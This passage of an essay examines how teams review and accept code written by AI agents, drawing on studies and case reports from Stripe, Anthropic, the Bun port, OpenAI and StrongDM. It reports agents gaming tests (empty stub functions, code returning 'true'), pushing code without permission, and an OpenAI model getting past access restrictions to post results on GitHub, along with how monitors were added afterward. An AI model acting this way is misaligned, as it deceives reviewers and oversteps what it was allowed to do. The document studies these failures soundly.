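The revert rate mostly measures obvious breakages, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. An export button that crashes the portal will probably be removed within the hour. If the export contains only 25 tickets, the staff may not notice for months, and the developer will then probably repair the button instead of removing it. Two hundred lines of duplicate CSV code will never cause a revert.

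The revert rate can also stay flat while quality declines. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts a fifth of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the faulty share doubles to 20% but the team catches only a tenth, the rate is still 2%. The team would be more likely to miss faults this way with fewer human reviewers, although users and automated monitoring can also find them.

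Customers are affected by the number of failures rather than the rate. He et al. estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, developers made 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether those fixes addressed old problems or new ones that agents had introduced. The pull requests developers opened in the same project in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-authored change were no more likely to be bug fixes than new features, but hidden faults may take longer than two weeks to surface.

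Later rework would be a more sensitive measure than reverts, which miss code that is corrected without being undone. He and colleagues cite research by Popescu and colleagues in which code written by agents had higher churn, meaning that people or agents changed it more after it was merged. Churn can overstate correction, though, because teams also rewrite code to extend popular features. In a controlled experiment that He and colleagues also cite, developers who later built on code written with AI help faced no measurable penalty. A company could get closer to an answer by tracing each bug fix to the change that introduced the fault, and then comparing changes that people had reviewed with changes that only a tool had reviewed.

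### From more code to more software

Most companies seem to have reacted differently from the one He and colleagues studied. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from 2021 to March 2026 from more than 700 software companies. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after the companies introduced agents, but there was no statistically significant change in the rate at which they completed whole features.

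Most of these companies had an AI review tool by the end of the study, but people still wrote over three quarters of the review comments. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often as before and wrote 35% more comments per pull request. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The number of open requests is roughly the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait. With 23% more arriving and the average wait 49% longer, the backlog would be about 83% larger.

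Companies can therefore respond to the extra code by letting changes wait for human review or by merging them with less human attention. Chen and Stratton mostly observed the first response, while He and colleagues saw one company do much of both. Even with automated approval, that company's AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers.

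Completed features are a better measure of output than lines of code, but output can rise without more features if each one becomes more ambitious. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Output may still have increased by an amount too small to be statistically significant. Many of the companies had adopted agents recently and were still working out how to use them.

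Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in public repositories. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity in their data by up to 180% and software releases by 30%. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with data from over 100,000 GitHub developers. Agents that worked with a developer in real time raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, which means about seven times as many lines per release. By October the researchers had data on more than 500,000 developers, and Infobae reports that the gap widened as the tools became more autonomous.

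The researchers blame human bottlenecks in the later stages of the work. This explanation is consistent with the longer waits Chen and Stratton reported, but other causes could contribute. A team that releases every Friday will make 52 releases a year however much code it writes, and each release may contain more code. Agents also tend to write more lines than a job requires, and faster review would not turn those extra lines into features.

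### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Public projects on GitHub show how people treat agents' work when no single company sets the rules. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found that 61.38% had no recorded review. Agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments on the reviewed ones. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the share nobody looked at must be smaller than 61%, but the data don't show how much smaller.

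*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports more reassuring results. In the median project, the share of agents' pull requests merged without review was close to zero in every month from about May 2025, and the share of projects that reviewed none of their agents' pull requests fell steadily. The two studies' results can both be true, because a few busy projects can dominate a total. If nine projects each review all of their 10 pull requests and a tenth reviews none of its 200, then 69% of the pull requests have no review, but the median project reviews everything. The studies also used different samples.

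Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip according to risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to the code's structure that should not alter what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human contributors, the rates varied only from 8% to 14%. Merging test changes unread still carries a risk, though it seems sensible to worry less about code that doesn't run in the finished product. An agent that weakens a test can hide its next mistake, as in Osmani's example of the missing login option, so the team has a little less reason to trust each later test pass.

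Agents' pull requests on GitHub also merge faster than human ones, whereas at He and colleagues' company they merged more slowly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents often get small, well-defined jobs, such as updating documentation, which take less time to review. He and colleagues removed much of this difference in tasks by comparing pull requests by the same developer in the same month and adjusting for size. A fast merge on GitHub may therefore reflect the choice of task more than the quality of the work. Time to merge also excludes pull requests that never merged, and earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones.

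The number of review rounds varies between settings too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code, while He and colleagues found no difference. More rounds could mean worse code or more careful reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites evidence that people who review agents' work often use their comments to steer the agent, which makes them less independent judges of the result.

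*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed a sample of 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.20% of those reviewed only by bots, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by humans. Contributors or maintainers abandoned 34.88% of the first group and 21.60% of the second. Poor feedback may partly explain the difference, as most of the bots' reviews of rejected work contained few comments that anyone could act on. But maintainers are also more likely to spend time on a change they want. A pull request that interests nobody will receive only automated comments, and would probably have failed even if the bot's review had been excellent.

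### The laboratories' own figures

The companies that build the models use agents more heavily than most of their customers. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour agent tasks at OpenAI had needed human intervention. A success rate for long tasks therefore doesn't measure how often people could safely leave agents alone. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many others failed despite help. Interventions could range from a two-word answer to an hour spent finding a mistake, with very different effects on fan-out.

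Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a report on the company's engineering post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Growth was much slower on GitLab.com, which hosts code for many companies. Uploads of new code there rose by 50% in a year, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026).

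If a person spent one minute on each of 30,000 changes a day, review would take 500 hours a day. At ten minutes each, it would take 625 people working eight hours. Anthropic doesn't say what share of its changes a person reads, but it describes how one team of seven engineers reviews changes to the new system they built for storing and merging code. According to a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, they review every change to that system, but they examine what each change is meant to do instead of reading every line. The engineers found that their role was very often to tell Claude "no", for instance when it violated a basic design constraint or prepared for problems that might never arise.

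A reviewer who checks only intent might well catch the 25-ticket limit but would have to rely on automated tests to find the mishandled comma. Anthropic's engineers say their system is among the best tested they have worked on. The claim is plausible, because agents can write tests as quickly as code, but it comes from the people who built the system.

Anthropic's Claude Code team also divides code review by risk. Willison reports that Claude Tag, an agent that people direct from Slack, lands 65% of the team's product pull requests. People still review critical changes, but the team increasingly relies on automated review for the outer layers of the product.

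The larger volume has also changed when Anthropic tests its code. Many companies test each change in turn against the latest version of the code before merging it. A single queue of this kind no longer works with thousands of changes arriving in parallel, so Anthropic concentrates on automated tests that run after a merge and before the software goes into use. Claude repairs the conflicts that turn up. Some of the 30,000 daily merges counted as output may therefore contain faults that an older process would have caught before merging, and others may be repairs to changes merged shortly before.

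## Case reports from organisations

Case reports describe in detail how a team divides work between people and agents. Records from hundreds of companies contain little of this detail, though they can show that review became less thorough or slower. One honest report can show that an arrangement is possible, and it may describe faults nobody had thought to look for. It can't show how often the arrangement works, because that would require counting every team that tried it, including those that gave up.

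Teams that abandon their attempts to use agents seldom write about them. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recalls setting aside a week to see whether agents could translate a large program into another language. He didn't expect it to work, and if it hadn't, he might have deleted the attempt and published nothing. Several of the people quoted below also work for companies that sell agents. Their accounts of what went wrong are probably more reliable than their praise, though people tend to write about failures they have already fixed.

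### A person reviews every result

The payments company Stripe built its own background agents, called minions. A run typically begins with a Slack message, and the agent is meant to complete the task in one attempt without help. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the company merged over 1,000 pull requests a week that minions had written entirely, a figure it later raised to over 1,300. People review every pull request. Stripe leaves the agents unattended because its developers' attention is scarce. It has obvious reasons to keep the review, since the code supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year and has to meet obligations to banks and regulators (InfoQ, 2026).

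At ten minutes each, 1,300 reviews a week take about 217 hours, the full working time of five or six people. A large engineering department can share that work, which would be much harder with Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day. But "human-reviewed" covers anything from a careful reading to the silent approvals that became common at the company that He and colleagues studied. A count of merged pull requests also leaves out those that reviewers rejected and the corrections they asked for.

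A developer writing in Tech Trenches counted the corrections that 17 pull requests needed after Claude Code had written the code. There were 32, almost two per pull request. Two reviewing agents criticised the plan before the developer read it, then reviewed the code over several rounds before the developer did. They caught a serious security hole that let any user write into anyone else's chat. The reviewing agents used the same model that had written the code, so a separate copy of a model can find at least some of the model's errors.

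However, both reviewing agents wrongly defended the agent's decision to hide a copy button from visitors who weren't logged in, on the grounds that such visitors may only read. The agent had hidden it along with the buttons for rating an answer. The developer pointed out that copying text is a kind of reading. The agent also pushed code to the shared repository twice without permission, so the developer wrote a rule that it must ask before pushing, even when the plan includes that step. The developer reported that none of the 32 faults reached the live product, but that count excludes any faults that everyone missed.

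Outside software, Danjou also tries to decide on everything himself. Each of his five to twenty agents comes back to him for a decision within a couple of minutes. By the fan-out formula, a person keeping 20 such agents busy could give each one about 6 seconds at a time (2 minutes divided by 19), or 24 seconds with six agents. Having so little time for each agent helps explain why he has approved a sales email without properly reading it. On a bad day he has fifteen agents running and is overwhelmed by noon.

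He worries most that he gives the least thought to the decisions that most need his judgement. A sales email, for example, has no test suite to catch errors he misses. When he needs to think hard, he runs only one agent. He also suggests letting agents do proven kinds of work unattended, so that only risky decisions come back to him.

### Review graded by how easily a decision can be undone

Amazon has long called a decision that is easy to reverse a "two-way door" and one that is hard to reverse a "one-way door". *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes how Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for the coding product Kiro at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the distinction. Add-ons to Kiro are two-way doors, and Kam wants as many of them as possible. The way Kiro handles memory is a one-way door because users come to rely on it, so the team thinks about it for longer.

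Grading is meant to focus attention where a mistake would do the most harm. Its weak point is the sorting, because something that was easy to reverse can become hard to reverse without anyone deciding that it should. A ticket export, for example, looks easy to change on the day an agent builds it. Six months later, the finance department may have built a monthly report that depends on the order of its columns, and changing that order would break the report.

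One of Kam's engineers may have as many as 50 agents running at once. If each agent needed 4 minutes of attention at a time, it would have to work alone for 196 minutes while the engineer attended to the other 49. But these agents plan, write, review and fix code for one another, so many of them presumably never report to a person. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much one engineer supervises.

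The engineers put much of their effort in before the run, splitting up the work and writing down the team's conventions. Kam says that without this planning, an agent may produce code that suits its own task but is "not great for everyone else". She still expects engineers to make sure the agents' output is right.

Doerrfeld's article warns that people can game counts of code and pull requests, and recommends tracking rollbacks and re-prompts instead. Rollbacks, like reverts, mostly reveal obvious breakages. Re-prompts could show more about whether the agent did what the developer intended, since a developer who asks again has usually received something else. A drop in re-prompts would be ambiguous, though, because developers also re-prompt less when they stop checking the agent's work.

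### One agent coordinates the others

Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac applications. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), he recalls running several agent sessions by hand. He copied bug reports from the customer support session into a coding session and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

Groth now talks mainly to "orchestrators", agents that do none of the building themselves. Each product or area, such as marketing, has its own orchestrator, which takes his ideas, starts a session for each result he wants, and brings him the questions that need a decision. Each session has its own branch and working copy, and a fresh agent reviews the code before it is merged. A higher-level orchestrator routes new work, follows up on anything that has stalled, and sends him a summary every morning. Groth makes the decisions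 about taste, direction and money himself.

Groth no longer has to check a dozen sessions, so he should miss fewer that are waiting for him. He first tried the arrangement with Codex and still went into individual sessions a lot. After he moved to Claude Opus 5.5, his product Backdrop had 478 pull requests merged in two weeks, and another, Sensei, had 662 merged in five days, or about 132 a day. Spending ten minutes on each of Sensei's would take Groth 22 hours a day, so he can't be reading most of them closely.

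Backdrop also gained 2,028 commits in those two weeks, more than in the previous five years. Part of this increase comes from more frequent commits, since Groth used to work for a day or more before making one. He credits the new model with the rest because the set-up stayed the same, but by then he had about a month's practice with orchestrators.

The arrangement puts two layers of agents between Groth and the code, which can make faults harder to trace, as Sheridan and Hennessy warned. An agent that misreads a request won't raise a question about it, so the orchestrator has nothing to pass on. The orchestrator also decides which questions deserve Groth's time, and if it leaves out one he should have seen, nothing in his morning summary will show the omission.

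### Accepting work on tests

Some teams merge code that no person has read in full. Sumner did so with Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the strictest version, at the security company StrongDM, where people may not review code at all.

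| | Bun | OpenAI's internal product | StrongDM's AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 supervising engineer | 3, later 7 | 3 |
| Agents | Up to 64 at once | Not given | Not given |
| Period | 11 days | 5 months | From July 2025 |
| Output | About 1 million added lines | About 1 million lines in 1,500 pull requests | Security software and copies of six online services |
| Reading by people | Much of the code | Optional | None |
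| Main checks | Existing tests, reviewing agents | Reviewing agents, tests, fixed rules | Hidden scenarios that a model judges |
| Reported failures | 19 regressions | One day a week lost to clean-up | Code written only to pass tests |

#### The Bun port

Sumner wanted to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Anthropic owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 workflows, each of them a loop in which agents wrote, reviewed and corrected code:

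1. Sumner discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents.
2. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent translated the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents didn't see the translator's reasoning and had instructions to find out why the code was wrong.
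4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six platforms.

Within about two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some agents ran Git commands that disturbed the others' unsaved work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, he changed the instructions for the loop instead of repairing the code by hand, which is what Morris means by a person "on the loop". One new rule required the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

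The 64 agents ran in four workflows, so Sumner was following four loops, about as many as the sessions that Long and colleagues' interviewees ran. He couldn't have read everything, since that would have meant reading more than 3,800 lines an hour, day and night, for all 11 days. Instead he compared many passages with the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and made sure that the tests were running and not being skipped. Then he merged the change himself. Between the merge and the release, the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review.

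A port suits this method unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, which leaves little to guess. Bun's tests contained more than a million assertions (individual checks of a result) and were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Even so, 19 new faults got through, which the team has since fixed. In one case, a check in the Zig code also performed a necessary step. Released builds leave out the Rust version of that check, so they skipped the step too, although developer builds still worked.

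The port is widely used. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says the port cost about $165,000. His estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is a guess, since he also says nobody would ever have started that project.

#### OpenAI's internal product

Lopopolo's team began with an empty repository and no earlier program to copy. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, asks other agents to do the same, and revises it until they all approve. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, a team loses less by correcting mistakes later than by waiting. He adds that this policy would be irresponsible on a team with low output.

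The harm a fault can do also matters. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, and most of them could presumably put up with a broken page until an agent fixed it, but Stripe can't treat a lost payment that way.

The agents copied whatever patterns were already in the repository, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Then they wrote down principles, enforced some of them with custom linters, and had background agents look for violations and propose small repairs. Most of these repairs take less than a minute to review. This is one of the clearest reports of the outer loop saving people work, as the optimists expect, but Lopopolo doesn't count the faults before and after the change.

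The team also tried putting all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up context the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. McMillan had found that length had no effect up to 500 lines, but his experiment used a single artificial instruction that couldn't go out of date.

Lopopolo warns other teams against expecting the same results without similar investment, and doesn't know whether the code will stay coherent over several years. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, is more cautious and recommends directing people's input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it.

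#### StrongDM's unread code

StrongDM sells software that controls who has access to a company's systems. McCarthy, its chief technology officer, justifies the ban on human review by citing a change he noticed in late 2024, when agents on long runs began to "compound correctness rather than error". At first, his team's agents still cheated by writing code that simply returned "true", which passed narrow tests but did nothing useful.

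The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the code base so that the agents can't tailor their code to them. Agents run the software through each scenario many times, and a model judges the results:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs observed.

A high score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and one fails every time while the rest always pass. Satisfaction is 99%, but if the failing scenario tests whether a dismissed employee loses access, the product isn't fit to sell.

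StrongDM's AI team had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and the login service Okta so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison saw these copies when he visited in October 2025 (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). A copy that behaves differently from the real service could let faulty software pass. Jay Taylor, one of the team's three engineers, guards against this by requiring each copy to work with the popular software libraries that connect to the original.

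According to StrongDM, people still define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter. In the ticket example, someone would write a scenario in which a support worker exports last year's tickets and expects all 4,000. Running it would reveal that the exported file has only 25 rows. Without such a scenario, the limit would probably go unnoticed, because no one reads the code that contains it.

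McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores or defect counts. It shows that three people can build a security product this way, which is surprising, but not that the product is secure. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the models writing the code and those judging it may share blind spots. Willison's main doubt is about cost. McCarthy tells teams to spend at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price.

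### Refusing agent-written code

SQLite, a database engine embedded in other programs, has the opposite policy. According to its *AGENTS.md*, the project doesn't accept code written by agents. It accepts their bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the fault, and people may send a patch to demonstrate a possible fix. The developers treat even a good pull request as a proof of concept and rewrite the change themselves. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, pointed to the file in June when Mariani (2026), in *Process for AI discovered vulns*, asked about fixes for vulnerabilities that AI tools find.

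Willison (2026), in *207 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, notes that a later edit made the refusal firmer by removing the word "currently". The refusal is one short sentence that gives no reason, but Willison also quotes an argument that would support it from Mario Zechner, who built the agent framework Pi. Zechner argues that people introduce faults slowly because they can only write so much in a day. He says a group of agents has no such limit, so small faults pile up before anyone feels the effects. Rewriting every change also keeps the developers' knowledge fresh, as Bainbridge would have advised. But a correct patch from an agent has to wait until a person has time to rewrite it.

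SQLite's developers still have to deal with agents under this policy. The project's forum received so many AI-generated bug reports, of varying quality, that the project created a separate forum for them. Hipp has been steadily making changes to resolve issues raised there, so at least some of the reports are useful. Requiring a test case helps because a developer can run it and see the fault without relying on the report's explanation. Ronacher, quoted in the same collection, complains that agents turn a user's simple observation into a long and confidently wrong diagnosis. He wants to know only what the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

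Other projects accept agents' code on conditions. Meltano's *Agentic Coding* welcomes it from contributors who have personally reviewed, understood and tested the change, and says maintainers will close pull requests that don't meet these conditions without reading them. SQLite instead leaves understanding the code to its own developers. Both policies depend partly on contributors' honesty, since a maintainer can't always tell who or what wrote a patch.

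### A pause and a repair at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when some staff began using, under monitoring, a general-purpose model that the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit theirs on GitHub. The model got past restrictions on outside access and published its results on GitHub. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use.

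OpenAI had designed its pre-deployment tests for shorter runs, and they missed this behaviour. Its controls also checked actions one at a time, so a series of steps, each acceptable on its own, could lead to a result that nobody would have approved. A supervisor who answers permission prompts has the same problem. The models were also worse at retaining instructions during long runs, much as Shen and colleagues found in their experiments.

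OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the session. The user reviews the agent's work only after such a pause, then decides whether the agent may continue. Because each false alarm interrupts the user, OpenAI has had to tune the first, deliberately cautious version to pause sessions less often.

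Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It published no rates, and the model doesn't always try the same thing again in a replay. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. That is encouraging, but the finding depends partly on the new monitor detecting any that occurred.

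### Who answers for the result

In most of these cases, the person who accepted the work is easy to identify. Sumner merged the Bun port himself, Stripe has a reviewer for each pull request, and Groth and Danjou run their own companies. At StrongDM, by contrast, people accept a process and a score, and none of them has looked at the code that might fail.

Stanford Law School's article uses StrongDM as an example to raise the question of who would be liable if an access system failed because of a module that nobody had read. Liability could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product. If a customer asked how the software was built, the vendor might truthfully answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it and the score was above the threshold. The customer would have no recognised standard for deciding whether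 that is good enough, and the contract probably contains the same disclaimers as it did when people reviewed every line.

The customer's contract is still with the seller, whoever or whatever wrote the code. It is less clear what the seller owes the customer and whether it can recover any of that from the model's developer. The article suggests that a confident vendor might offer a warranty based on how many scenarios it had tested. No vendor had done so when the article was published, and it predicts that insurers and investors will discourage the first vendor to try.

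The article predicts that when software fails and nobody has read its code, nobody will know why it failed or how to fix it. The Bun team's experience is evidence against the strongest form of this prediction, because the team fixed all 19 known regressions in code that agents had written. But the team had worked on the Zig version for years and deliberately kept its structure in the port. Lopopolo's and McCarthy's teams have no older version that their engineers wrote and understood.

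Teams can at least make responsibility easier to trace by having reviewers record how they checked each change. A merge record normally shows who or what accepted a change, but not whether a person read the code, tried the feature or looked only at a score. With that information, anyone investigating a later failure would know which parts of the program no person had examined.
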